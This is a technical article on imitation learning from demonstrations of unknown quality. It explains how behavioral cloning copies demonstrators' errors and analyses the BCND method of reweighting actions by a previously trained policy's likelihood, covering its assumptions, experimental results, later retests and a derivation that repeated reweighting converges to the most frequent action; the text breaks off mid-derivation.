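# Weighting noisy demonstrations by the learner's own likelihood, without quality labels

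## Learning from demonstrations of unknown quality

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller, learns a task from recordings of someone else doing it. The designer does not have to define a numerical reward for good behaviour, which is often hard, but what the agent learns depends on the recordings. People who steer a robot by remote control hesitate, take detours and make mistakes. Large datasets usually combine recordings from many operators of uneven skill, and often nobody has noted which recordings are good.

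One family of methods works without quality labels. These methods weight each recorded action in proportion to the probability that the learner, or an earlier copy of it, already gives that action. Some variants take the weight from a second learner trained alongside the first. Researchers have since used the same rule to fine-tune language models. Whether the learner acquires the skilled behaviour or merely the common one depends on how good and bad recordings are mixed.

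### Policies, returns and behavioral cloning

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a state s (for a robot arm, the positions and speeds of its joints and the objects around it). It takes an action a, earns a reward r(s,a) and moves to a next state that depends only on s and a. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, or the density where actions are continuous, like motor torques. The return of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1 at every step:

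J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

In imitation learning, the learner never sees the reward. It gets a set D of demonstrations, each a recorded sequence of states and the actions a demonstrator took in them. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020) defines a non-expert policy only by its reward, as one with a lower expected reward than the expert's. Under this definition, non-expert actions need not look erratic or rare.

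Behavioral cloning (BC) is the simplest way to learn from D. It treats each state as an input and the demonstrated action as the correct output, and fits the policy's parameters θ by maximising the average log-likelihood:

maximise over θ:  E₍ₛ,ₐ₎∼D [ log π_θ(a|s) ]

Every state-action pair has equal weight. Let p_D(a|s) be the fraction of demonstrated actions in state s that are a. Within one state, the average log-likelihood under the policy π equals −H(p_D) − KL(p_D‖π). The entropy H depends only on the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. A policy flexible enough to represent p_D therefore reaches the maximum only at π = p_D.

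Take a single state in which experts choose action A and everyone else chooses B, in a ratio of 60 to 40. If the policy gives A the probability p, BC maximises

0.6 log p + 0.4 log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.6/p = 0.4/(1 − p), so p = 0.6. The cloned policy makes the mistake four times in ten, the same rate as in the data. More training does not help, because the objective penalises any move towards the better policy. The average log-likelihood is −0.67 at p = 0.6, −1.85 at p = 0.99, and minus infinity for a policy that always chooses A. If a task required ten such choices in a row, the cloned policy would get all ten right in about 0.6% of attempts.

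A less flexible policy can do even worse. Suppose A means steering to −1 and B to +1, and the policy is a single Gaussian over steering angles. BC then centres the Gaussian at 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2, an angle that no demonstrator chose.

### What a mixture of demonstrators teaches

For a whole task, *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* models the distribution of demonstrated state-action pairs as a mixture:

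ρ′(s,a) = α ρ_E(s,a) + (1 − α) ρ_N(s,a)

Here ρ_E and ρ_N are the distributions of pairs that the expert policy π_E and the non-expert policy π_N produce in the environment. The expert share α is the fraction of pairs that come from the expert, which the paper assumes is more than one half. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) had already used the same form, with several non-optimal policies combined in the second term.

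Dividing ρ′(s,a) by the total weight of state s gives the proportions that BC copies there:

p_D(a|s) = α(s) π_E(a|s) + (1 − α(s)) π_N(a|s)

α(s) = α ρ_E(s) / [ α ρ_E(s) + (1 − α) ρ_N(s) ]

The local expert share α(s) can differ greatly from α. Suppose α is 0.6 and non-experts reach a state s three times as often as experts, perhaps because it follows a common mistake. Then α(s) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 3) = 1/3, so non-experts supply two thirds of the examples of how to recover, even though experts supply most of the dataset.

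Return is a sum of rewards weighted by how often each state-action pair occurs, so it is linear in the distribution of pairs. With unlimited data, the cloned policy therefore earns αJ(π_E) + (1 − α)J(π_N), the weighted average of its teachers' returns. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove the corresponding result for models that predict one output at a time. If all demonstrators answer the same inputs equally often, the trained model never beats the best of them. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, instead let each demonstrator's share of the data vary with the input, as when lawyers write more than others about law. For two demonstrators, they show that the model can beat both only if the one who does better on an input also tends to supply more of the data for it.

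A simple way to improve a cloned policy's performance is to sample from it at low temperature, which favors its most probable actions. In the 60/40 state, always taking the most probable action means choosing A. Zhang and colleagues show that low-temperature sampling amounts to a majority vote among the demonstrators. They trained one chess model on games by players rated up to 1000 and another on games by players rated up to 1300. At a temperature close to zero, both played at about 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players, which they attribute to less diverse data.

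The vote can be right even when most demonstrators are wrong, provided their errors are spread across different answers. Abreu and colleagues simulated 100 demonstrators who each knew only 20% of a set of invented facts and erred independently on the rest. A language model trained on their text got more than 80% of the facts right when it gave its most probable answer. But the simulation made the errors independent. When non-experts share a misconception, as Abreu and colleagues note they often do, the vote returns that misconception.

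Real demonstrations are messier than those in the mixture model. Tang, He and colleagues (2026), in *AWLS*, point out that even successful robot demonstrations contain hesitant and indirect stretches, which BC copies as faithfully as the efficient ones. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, measured the effect of skill on robomimic, a public collection of human demonstrations for simulated robot arms whose creators graded the operators by experience. On a task of placing a square nut on a rod, policies cloned from 100 demonstrations by the better operators succeeded within 25 seconds in 55% of episodes, compared with 35% for policies cloned from the worse operators. With a limit of 100 seconds, the success rates were 57% and 52%, so the second group had mostly inherited slowness from its operators. When the task was moving a can between bins, most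 of the gap remained at the longer limit.

Pooling the operators' demonstrations reduced success more than the average of teachers would suggest. On the nut task, with 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, a half-and-half set gave 47% success, below either group alone. The average describes the limit of unlimited data, and with only 100 recordings, fitting several styles at once seems to lower success further. Guo and colleagues found a similar loss when they pooled two *good* operators. The evidence from two simulated tasks and four operators shows that the loss occurs, but not how large it is elsewhere.

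The same experiment shows how easily one can misjudge the expert share. The worse operators' demonstrations lasted 1.93 times as long on average, so they supplied 66% of the training sequences in the half-and-half set. The better operators therefore made up half the recordings but only about a third of the state-action pairs, the unit in which α is measured and on which BC ordinarily trains.

### Adversarial imitation

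*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the main alternative to BC, now known as GAIL, which does not remove the mixture either. GAIL alternates between training two networks, a discriminator and a policy. The discriminator is trained to distinguish demonstrated state-action pairs from those the policy produces. The policy is trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward, and receives more reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as demonstrations. In the ideal case, training stops when the two distributions of pairs are identical. Because only one policy produces any given distribution, the learner then behaves as the demonstrator did. The policy must act in the environment during training. Ho and Ermon needed about as many trial steps as it had taken to train their experts from the true reward, which is tolerable in a simulator but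 slow or damaging on a physical robot. However, GAIL needed fewer demonstrations than BC on most of their tasks. Given mixed demonstrations, GAIL matches ρ′, and the only policy that produces ρ′ is the same state-by-state blend of π_E and π_N that BC converges to.

### Weighting the demonstrations

If equal treatment of the pairs causes the trouble, the obvious remedy is to treat them unequally. Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, generalise the BC objective by multiplying each term by a weight f(s,a):

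maximise over θ:  E₍ₛ,ₐ₎∼D [ f(s,a) log π_θ(a|s) ]

The earlier argument carries over, with f(s,a) p_D(a|s) in place of p_D(a|s). A flexible policy converges to

π(a|s) = f(s,a) p_D(a|s) / Σₐ′ f(s,a′) p_D(a′|s)

so only the ratios between weights in the same state affect the answer. An ideal weight exists. Let c(s,a) = αρ_E(s,a)/ρ′(s,a) be the probability that a given pair came from the expert. Weighting by c turns the average over ρ′ into α times an average over ρ_E, and the objective becomes BC on the expert's data alone. Wu and colleagues call this quantity the confidence score and ask people to supply it for part of the data. Other choices of f put something else in its place.

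Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, use a discriminator, but give it a different job from the one in GAIL: it separates a small set of trusted expert pairs from the rest of the data. Its output d, which they keep between 0.1 and 0.9, is high for pairs that resemble the trusted ones, and each pair outside the trusted set gets the weight 1/(1 − d). A pair at the top of the range thus counts nine times as much as one at the bottom. Sasaki and Yamashina's own algorithm, BCND, sets f to the probability that a previously trained policy gives the action. The 60/40 state shows how the choices differ after one round of training:

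| Choice of f | Weight on A | Weight on B | Resulting probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BC | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Confidence score, known exactly | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Discriminator with d = 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B | 5 | 1.25 | 0.86 |
| Own likelihood, taken from a policy trained by BC | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.69 |

The last row is calculated as 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16). The learner had no quality labels, and A's probability rose only because A was already the more likely action. If B had been the skilled action, the same step would have cut the probability of skilled behaviour from 0.40 to 0.31, whereas plain BC would have left it at 0.40.

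### Doing without labels

The confidence score and the discriminator both rely on information from people, as do most methods that cope well with mixed data. Wu and colleagues propose two such methods, 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, which build on GAIL and need confidence scores for some of the pairs. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) describes T-REX, which needs a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best and uses it to infer a reward for reinforcement learning.

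A label-free method has no confidence scores, no rankings and no subset of demonstrations known to be expert. A record of which attempts succeeded is also a quality label. Tang and colleagues use one to estimate how much better than usual each action was, and weight the actions accordingly. Among label-free methods, BCND learns from the recordings alone, while those derived from GAIL still have to act in the environment.

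Without quality labels, a method needs some other assumption to tell experts from non-experts, because swapping the names "expert" and "non-expert" in the mixture model doesn't change the data. Brown and colleagues noted in 2019 that existing methods for unlabelled data needed a majority of expert demonstrations, and Xu and colleagues say the same of BCND. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) still list mostly optimal data among the field's common assumptions, along with quality labels and known levels of expertise. Their own method drops all three but needs to know which demonstrator recorded each pair. It compares demonstrators of different skill to sort the pairs into two groups, then asks an expert about a few pairs, or even one, to identify the good group.

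Own-likelihood weighting uses no quality labels. It relies on the dominant-mode assumption that, in each state, the skilled action is the one with the highest probability or density among the demonstrated actions. This assumption can fail even when the overall expert share is above one half, because the expert share in a particular state, α(s), can still be below one half. It can also hold when the expert share is lower, because non-experts' errors may be spread over many different actions.

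## Weighting each action by a previously trained policy

In BCND, Sasaki and Yamashina repeat own-likelihood weighting over several rounds, with each round's policy supplying the weights for the next.

### The algorithm

The designer chooses the number of policies in an ensemble, K, and the number of rounds, M. Training then follows these steps:

1. Split the demonstrations D into K disjoint parts, and give every state-action pair the weight 1.
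2. Train K neural networks from fresh random parameters, one on each part, by maximising the weighted log-likelihood. With all weights at 1, the first round is plain BC.
3. Average the networks' probabilities into one policy, π(a|s) = (1/K) Σₖ πₖ(a|s).
4. Freeze a copy of this policy as π_old, and give every pair in D the new weight π_old(a|s).
5. Go back to step 2 until M rounds are complete. The last average is the learned policy.

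From the second round on, π_old(a|s) replaces f(s,a) in the weighted BC objective. Each round's weights replace the previous ones instead of multiplying them, and always apply to the original demonstrations.

In the steering example, repeating the weighting moves the policy towards the more common action. There, 60% of the demonstrated actions were at −1 and 40% at +1, and BC centred a single Gaussian policy at −0.2. That Gaussian has a variance of 0.96, so its density is about 1.5 times as high at −1, the nearer point, as at +1. With these densities as weights, the actions at −1 account for 69% of the total weight, and the second round moves the centre to −0.39. The next three rounds move it to −0.58, −0.79 and −0.98. The Gaussian also narrows as it moves, which increases the ratio between the weights, and in the fifth round an action at −1 has 69 times the weight of an action at +1.

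Sasaki and Yamashina illustrate the process with a similar toy example and compare it to mean shift, an older algorithm that finds the densest part of a cloud of points by moving repeatedly to a local average. In the steering example, the policy later moves towards −1 because of the weights. They also credit a mode-seeking property of the KL divergence that BC minimises, but the first round put the policy between the two modes, where nobody steered. A policy flexible enough to represent both peaks would keep both and change their heights, giving each action a probability proportional to a power of its demonstrated frequency.

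Continuous actions bring a practical complication, because their weights are densities, which can be far below 1 or well above it. To keep small weights from slowing the training, Sasaki and Yamashina multiply their base learning rate of 10⁻⁴ by

η = K / Σₖ πₖ,old( μₖ,old(s) | s )

where μₖ,old(s) is the centre of the k-th old Gaussian. So η is the reciprocal of the average peak density. In their networks the width of each Gaussian does not depend on the state, which makes η a single number for the whole round. In the steering example, the peak density is 0.41 after the first round and about 2 after the fifth, so η would fall from 2.5 to 0.5. The factor leaves the ratios between weights alone and hence does not change what the policy converges to. Their optimiser, Adam, already divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which cancels most of any constant factor in the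 weights. In practice, then, η mainly changes the size of the steps.

The ratios become more extreme as the number of action dimensions grows. An action one standard deviation from the centre in every dimension is ordinary, but it has only 61% of the peak density with one dimension, 22% with three and 5% with six. A robot with six motors therefore learns mostly from the small share of its data close to the old policy's centre. Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026) write in *Good in Bad (GiB)* that BCND has trouble converging in high-dimensional tasks with camera input. This loss of usable data is one possible reason.

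Training takes K × M times as much compute as BC, if every network takes as many training steps as a BC policy would. Sasaki and Yamashina used K = M = 5 throughout, so they trained 25 networks, but the robot uses only the last five. The rounds must run one after another, but the networks within a round can train in parallel.

The ensemble's benefit is less obvious. Sasaki and Yamashina point to Jensen's inequality. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the combined policy scores at least as well on the weighted objective as its members do on average. But this holds for any ensemble and any non-negative weights, including the weights of 1 in plain BC. The disjoint split probably helps more specifically by limiting the effect of memorisation. A network that has memorised a bad action will give it a high density, and hence a high weight in the next round.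 With five disjoint parts, four of the five networks that determine an action's first weight were not trained on that action.

### Four assumptions about the demonstrator

Sasaki and Yamashina model the demonstrator as a true expert who sometimes slips. They assume the following:

1. The true expert is optimal. No other policy earns more, whether one compares policies on the states they reach themselves or on states that another policy reached.
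2. At every time step, the demonstrator follows the expert policy with probability 1 − ε. With a small probability ε, the demonstrator instead follows a policy picked at random from an unknown set. This probability does not depend on the state.
3. After the first slip, the demonstrator may enter states that the expert never visits, and the only guarantee about the rewards there is that they are not negative. The recordings also contain both good and bad actions for the states in which slips begin.
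4. The demonstrator's expected reward per step never rises during an episode, because the chance of an earlier slip keeps growing.

The second assumption matters most for own-likelihood weighting. If slips are equally likely in every state, the local expert share α(s) is 1 − ε in every state. With ε below one half, good actions are then the majority in every state. This excludes cases like the earlier one, in which non-experts supplied most of the examples of how to recover from a mistake.

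People tend to make mistakes where the task is hard. Sasaki and Yamashina acknowledge that in the real world ε often depends on the state, and leave that case to future work. Yu, Han and Tsang (2024), in *USN*, studied both state-dependent and state-independent errors in tasks with discrete actions, including urban driving, where the learner chooses commands such as "left" or "straight". They report that earlier imitation learning methods fell short of expert performance with both kinds of error, especially when the errors depended on the state.

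The third assumption fails if the recordings contain only bad actions for a state and similar states, because weighting then has no good action to favor.

### What the lower bound establishes

From these assumptions, Sasaki and Yamashina derive a lower bound on the return of the demonstrator's own error-prone policy, π_D. For an episode of T steps, without discounting,

J(π_D) ≥ C(ε) · E_π[ J_D(π) ]

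C(ε) = (1/T) · [ 1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … + (1 − ε)ᵀ⁻¹ ]

Here J_D(π) is the total reward that a policy π would earn on the states in the demonstrations, and the average is over the non-optimal policies that the demonstrator slips into. The term (1 − ε)ᵗ is the probability of completing t steps without a slip. The proof counts the expected reward up to and including the step of the first slip and sets all later reward to zero. It then replaces the expert's reward with the lower reward of the non-optimal policies, which loosens the bound further.

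The factor C(ε) shrinks quickly in long episodes. With 1,000 steps, it is 0.63 for ε = 0.001, 0.10 for ε = 0.01, and 0.01 for ε = 0.1.

A corollary applies the bound to a learner that acts non-optimally with probability at most ε + ζ. The ζ comes from imperfect training, and more data can reduce it. The ε comes from faithfully copying the demonstrator's errors, so more data doesn't remove it with plain BC. Sasaki and Yamashina conclude that the demonstrator's errors cancel much of what a learner gains from BC, and that a better method must push the learner's error rate below the demonstrator's.

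The bound does not prove the first half of that conclusion, because a lower bound close to zero still allows high returns. For example, a walking robot that stumbles and recovers keeps earning reward, but the proof counts that reward as zero. Neither the bound nor any theorem in the paper shows that BCND's reweighting rounds reduce the error rate, so support for them comes from the argument about modes and from experiments.

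### The 2021 experiments

Sasaki and Yamashina tested BCND on four locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: Ant (a four-legged robot), HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), Hopper (a single leg) and Walker2d (a two-legged walker). They trained an expert for each task by reinforcement learning and let it act in the simulator. With probability ε, they replaced its action with a bad one. They varied ε from 0 to 0.5 and used three kinds of bad action: a uniformly random action, the expert's action plus Gaussian noise, and a fixed action of zero. The datasets held between 5,000 and 100,000 state-action pairs. They scaled the scores so that the expert gets 1 and a random policy gets 0.

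BCND did much better than a single BC policy on all four tasks, and also on four simpler tasks with discrete actions. At ε = 0.3 with uniformly random errors, more data hardly improved an ensemble of BC policies but raised BCND to the expert's level. We would expect this if BCND removes the copied errors and BC does not.

An ablation on 50,000 pairs separated the weighting from the ensemble. The scores are averages over three runs:

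| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single BC policy | 0.149 | 0.305 | 0.258 | 0.071 | 0.196 |
| Ensemble of five BC policies | 0.664 | 0.459 | 0.352 | 0.279 | 0.438 |
| Weighting alone, one network per round | 0.272 | 0.505 | 0.405 | 0.281 | 0.366 |
| One final network, weights from an ensemble of five | 0.517 | 0.907 | 0.778 | 0.414 | 0.654 |
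| Full BCND | 0.995 | 1.058 | 0.573 | 0.364 | 0.747 |

The ensemble alone raised the average by 0.242 over a single BC policy, and weighting alone raised it by 0.170. Together they raised it by 0.551, more than the sum of the two, so the gain can't be divided uniquely between them. For someone who already trains an ensemble, adding weighting gave a further gain of 0.309 on average, ranging from 0.085 on Walker2d to 0.599 on HalfCheetah.

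Results also varied widely between tasks, which the average of 0.747 does not show. BCND matched the expert on Ant and HalfCheetah but reached little more than half of the expert's level on Hopper and about a third on Walker2d. On those two harder tasks, a single final network trained with weights from an ensemble scored higher than the full method. This may be because each member of the full method's final ensemble trains on only a fifth of the data, but that is a guess, since each entry is based on only three runs.

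The fourth row suggests that the quality of the weights matters a lot. When an ensemble of five supplied the weights for a single final network, the average rose from 0.366 to 0.654. This fits the idea that a network gives unreliable weights to actions it has memorised. But five final networks with weights from only one old policy averaged 0.73, almost as good as the full method, so an ensemble at either stage gave most of the improvement.

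### More than half of the actions random

Sasaki and Yamashina also compared BCND with methods that use labels or trial runs in the simulator. For Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, they generated 10,000 pairs at each of 20 values of ε, from 0.05 to 1.0, and used uniformly random actions as the errors. Every method received all 200,000 pairs. The average ε was 0.525, so more than half of the actions were random.

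BCND still reached expert level, scoring 1.06 on Ant, 1.09 on HalfCheetah and 1.00 on Hopper. Of the two methods that use confidence scores, 2IWIL scored 1.04, 1.02 and 1.22 on the same tasks, while IC-GAIL exceeded the expert on Hopper but scored 0.63 on Ant. T-REX and GAIL scored well below the expert on all three tasks. It is unclear how informative the confidence scores were, because Sasaki and Yamashina describe assigning a confidence of 1 to demonstrations with ε = 0 and 0 to all others, but the lowest ε in this comparison was 0.05.

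The result fits the dominant-mode assumption, which requires the good actions to form the highest peak, even if they are a minority. Uniformly random actions form no peak. Suppose an action is one number between −1 and 1, and the expert's choices follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2. If 52.5% of the actions are uniformly random, they contribute a density of 0.26 everywhere, while the expert's 47.5% contribute 0.95 at their peak. Each additional motor adds another such number to the action and makes the expert's peak about four times higher relative to the random background.

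The local expert share α(s) was probably also above the overall share of 0.475 in the states the expert usually visits. A robot that acts at random most of the time soon falls or drifts into states that the expert never visits, so the worst demonstrations contributed few actions to the expert's usual states.

Later descriptions of BCND tend not to distinguish scattered errors from errors that resemble each other. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) says it relies on a majority of high-quality demonstrations. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, write that it falls short when most of the data is not expert behaviour. This warning makes sense only when the errors resemble each other.

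Errors can also form the highest peak when they are a minority. In the main experiments, Sasaki and Yamashina got worse results when the bad action was always zero than with either kind of random error, even though ε never exceeded one half. A repeated action concentrates all its probability at one point. Suppose the expert supplies 70% of the actions in a state, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other 30% cluster around a bad action with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expert's peak has a density of 0.56 and the bad one 1.20. Whether a Gaussian policy moves to the bad peak depends on the policy's width when the weighting starts, since a wide Gaussian responds more to the broad distribution of actions than to a narrow spike.

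This is the most serious limitation that Sasaki and Yamashina state. They write that the learner fits the non-optimal policy if the main mode of the mixture is nearer to that policy's mode than to the expert's, either because ε is large or because the bad actions are more sharply peaked. This can happen in ordinary use. An operator who pauses and lets go of the joystick, for example, may well produce a long run of identical zero commands. The other limitations they state are the computation required and the need for enough data to keep ζ small.

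### A retest against a plain ensemble

In *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models* (October 2025), Chen, Yong and Sun compared BCND with a BC ensemble of the same size. They used BCND as a baseline for their own method, DMDR, so they had no particular reason to maximize BCND's performance. In their tasks, a simulated robot arm picks up an object (FetchPick) or pushes it to a target (FetchPush), a robot hand turns a block (HandRotate), and a two-legged robot walks (Walker).

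Chen and colleagues started from expert recordings and added zero-mean Gaussian noise to the states and, independently, to the actions. Each state and each action had a 20% chance of corruption, or 40% in HandRotate. About 64% of the pairs were therefore entirely clean, but in HandRotate only 36% were. The results below are means and standard deviations over five random seeds, as success rates for the first three tasks and as returns for Walker:

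| Task | Single BC policy | Ensemble of five BC policies | BCND with five policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FetchPick | 44.4% ± 11.0 | 51.4% ± 6.7 | 52.9% ± 12.7 |
| FetchPush | 68.0% ± 4.8 | 72.3% ± 3.2 | 71.0% ± 18.0 |
| HandRotate | 45.6% ± 6.2 | 51.0% ± 4.3 | 55.0% ± 4.5 |
| Walker | 4,457 ± 1,051 | 5,171 ± 395 | 5,145 ± 740 |

BCND beat the single policy on every task, but the plain ensemble accounts for most of the improvement. Weighting added 1.5 percentage points on FetchPick and 3.9 on HandRotate, but it lowered the result on FetchPush by 1.2 points and the return on Walker by less than 1%. With five seeds, even the HandRotate difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error. BCND's results also varied far more between seeds on three of the four tasks, which Chen and colleagues attribute to noisy samples influencing the weights early in training.

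A difference in the ensembles may help explain why weighting added so much in 2021 and so little here. Chen and colleagues trained all five BCND networks on the full dataset, in different random orders, instead of splitting the data among them. They had tested three ways of building a plain BC ensemble, and five networks trained on disjoint parts of the data did worse than a single network on three of the four tasks. On FetchPick, the split ensemble succeeded in 30.6% of episodes, compared with 51.4% for the ensemble trained on the full dataset.

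The amount of data probably explains this reversal. In the 2021 ablation, each of the five networks had about 10,000 pairs, while splitting the FetchPick data five ways leaves each network only 2,000. Ensembling itself does seem to help more generally. *Swarm Behavior Cloning* (2024), which studies disagreement between ensemble members, also found that a plain ensemble beat a single BC policy in most environments.

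Training on the full dataset gave BCND better networks. The plain ensemble was trained the same way, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of weighting. But training on the full dataset also removed the safeguard of having each action scored mostly by networks that were not trained on it. After many passes through the data, all five networks may have partly memorised the same corrupted pairs and given them too much weight. Splitting the data only to compute the weights, then training the final policies on all of it, would keep both advantages, but neither group tested this.

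### Keeping the cleaner half

DMDR did much better on FetchPick, where a single policy succeeded 90.5% of the time. On HandRotate, its five-policy version scored 55.4%, about the same as BCND. DMDR also has no quality labels and assumes that good data is common, but it uses the assumption differently. Chen and colleagues first compress states and actions with neural networks. They then rank the states and the actions separately by local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a data point is compared with its neighbours, and trust the less isolated half of each.

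If only the state or only the action in a pair is suspect, a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise step by step) repairs that part. The filter discards a pair only when both parts are suspect. DMDR tries to recover the information in a damaged pair, while BCND can only give the pair less influence.

Chen and colleagues justify the cut at one half by a majority-clean assumption, which means that at least half of the data is clean. They varied the trusted fraction on FetchPick:

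| Trusted fraction | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 53.8% | 70.6% | 84.6% | 87.8% | 90.5% | 32.6% | 3.0% |

Success collapsed as soon as the trusted fraction fell below one half. Chen and colleagues read the peak at 50% as matching their assumption, but this test never broke the assumption, because about 80% of the states and 80% of the actions were clean in every column. Stricter cuts threw away good data. Their counts of discarded pairs imply that the fully trusted set, on which the diffusion models train, shrank from about 2,640 pairs at 50% to 1,760 at 40% and 990 at 30%. They mention the loss of coverage themselves.

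They also warn that some rare actions are essential, such as closing the gripper on an object. A filter that ranks actions without regard to the state can mistake these for noise. Own-likelihood weighting is less prone to this error. If nearly every demonstrator closes the gripper once it surrounds the object, that action is probable in that state, even if it is rare in the dataset as a whole.

### Different kinds of noise

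The two groups also simulated different faults. In the 2021 experiments, a uniformly random action *replaced* the expert's. These random actions average zero, so they pull the mean of the data towards zero. If the correct torque is 0.8 and ε is 0.3, the average demonstrated torque is 0.56, and a Gaussian policy trained by BC learns that value as its mean. Adding data or networks only makes the estimate of this wrong value more precise. Weighting can correct the error because the distribution of demonstrated torques still peaks at 0.8.

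Chen and colleagues *added* zero-mean noise to the expert's action, so the demonstrated actions still average 0.8 and BC has no such bias to correct. The remaining error is random error from a limited dataset, which an ensemble reduces by averaging. Weighting can still narrow the policy's Gaussian, which helps if the robot samples its actions from it but not if the robot always takes the mean.

Noise in the states is different because it pairs a correct action with the wrong state, and the weight π_old(a|s) is computed from that recorded state. The pair loses influence if the action is unlikely there under the old policy, and does little harm if the action is likely. But when the corrupted state lies far from the rest of the data, the old policy's action probabilities are unreliable.

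The recordings also differed in when the errors were introduced. In the 2021 experiments, the slips happened in the simulator, so the data included their effects on what came next. Chen and colleagues corrupted the recordings afterwards. Their experts had never left the right path, so the learner saw no real attempts to recover, successful or not.

In a further test on FetchPick, they gave the noise a constant offset of +0.4. BC's success rate fell from 44.4% to 8.8% with Gaussian noise, and from 74.8% to zero with uniform noise. One-sided error in a minority of the data should suit own-likelihood weighting better than the zero-mean noise of the main comparison, at least for the actions, but the test covered only BC and DMDR.

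Sagheb and Losey compared BCND with their own method, Counter-BC, across several noise models. Counter-BC considers the demonstrated actions and others close to them, and looks for a policy that chooses confidently among them. They simulated teachers in two driving tasks and a pole-balancing task. Some teachers added uniform or Gaussian noise to every action. Others, which Sagheb and Losey call ε-greedy, gave the right action most of the time and added uniform noise to the rest. BCND sometimes beat Counter-BC with the ε-greedy teachers, but not with the others.

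They explain that the most common action of an ε-greedy teacher is the correct one, which is the situation BCND was designed for. When uniform noise affects every action, all actions within a certain distance of the correct one are equally likely, so the distribution has a flat top instead of a peak. Gaussian noise on every action leaves a peak at the correct action, but BC already centres on it, so weighting adds little.

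This comparison may have put BCND at a disadvantage in two ways. Sagheb and Losey chose the learning rate and length of training in preliminary tests with ordinary BC and used the same settings for every method, whereas the 2021 algorithm adjusts its learning rate to the size of the weights. Their datasets were also small. They used 400 pairs to measure the effect of increasing noise, less than a tenth as many as in the smallest dataset in the original experiments.

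## What repeated reweighting converges to

Sasaki and Yamashina stopped BCND after five rounds and did not derive what it would converge to with more rounds. If the policy can represent any distribution of actions, the limit can be derived from their objective in a few lines. This derivation is not a published result about BCND, but its main step has a published proof in reinforcement learning.

### The power rule

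Let p be short for p_D, the demonstrated frequencies. In round m, the previous policy takes the place of f in the formula for weighted BC, so the best flexible policy is

π_m(a|s) = p(a|s) π_{m−1}(a|s) / Σₐ′ p(a′|s) π_{m−1}(a′|s)

The first round is plain BC, which gives π₁ = p. The second round then gives a policy proportional to p², the third to p³, and so on:

π_m(a|s) = p(a|s)ᵐ / Σₐ′ p(a′|s)ᵐ

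In the 60/40 state, every round multiplies the odds of A by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 60% | 69% | 77% | 84% | 88% | 98% | 99.97% |

In the limit, the policy always chooses the most frequent action. If several actions tie for most frequent, they share the probability equally. The formula depends only on how often each action appears, not on its quality, so if A were the unskilled action, five rounds would cut the skilled action's probability from 40% to 12%.

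*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves the same step for reward-weighted regression, a reinforcement learning method in which an agent acts, records the return that followed each action, and refits its policy to its own actions with the returns as weights. The paper shows that the new policy is the old one multiplied by each action's expected return and then normalised. BCND multiplies the old policy by p instead, so within one state it behaves like reward-weighted regression on a one-step task in which the reward for an action is how often demonstrators chose it.

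The convergence theorem for reward-weighted regression also applies to BCND. Without function approximation (that is, with a flexible policy), reward-weighted regression converges to the actions with the highest return, and BCND converges to the most frequent ones. Reward-weighted regression also provably never lowers the expected return from one step to the next, and BCND never lowers the average popularity of the policy's actions.

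The policy converges more slowly when the demonstrators' choices are more evenly split. In a state where they choose A 60% of the time and B 40%, the policy's probability of A passes 99% after 12 rounds. With a 51/49 split, this takes 115 rounds, and five rounds only bring it to 55%. A limited dataset is also more likely to show the wrong majority when the split is close. If demonstrators choose A 60% of the time and the data contains 20 of their choices, B outnumbers A in about 13% of such datasets, and repeated reweighting then moves the policy toward B.

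Raising probabilities to the power m and normalising them is the same as sampling at temperature 1/m. Five rounds of BCND therefore give the same policy as plain BC sampled at a temperature of 0.2, and the majority vote that Zhang and colleagues describe applies to both. With discrete actions and a flexible policy, a designer could skip the extra rounds and lower the temperature. If a robot always takes its most probable action, the extra rounds would not change its behaviour, because p and pᵐ peak at the same action. Any advantage BCND has over BC in such a robot must come from differences between real training and this ideal, such as limited data, parameters shared between states and policies that cannot represent p.

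### States with consistent behaviour count for more

The normalising sum in the update cancels if the policy can fit each state separately. A neural network shares its parameters across states, however, and has to trade off errors in one state against errors in another. Let d(s) be the fraction of recorded pairs in state s. The weighted objective is then

Σₛ d(s) Z(s) Σₐ q(a|s) log π_θ(a|s),  where Z(s) = Σₐ p(a|s) π_old(a|s)

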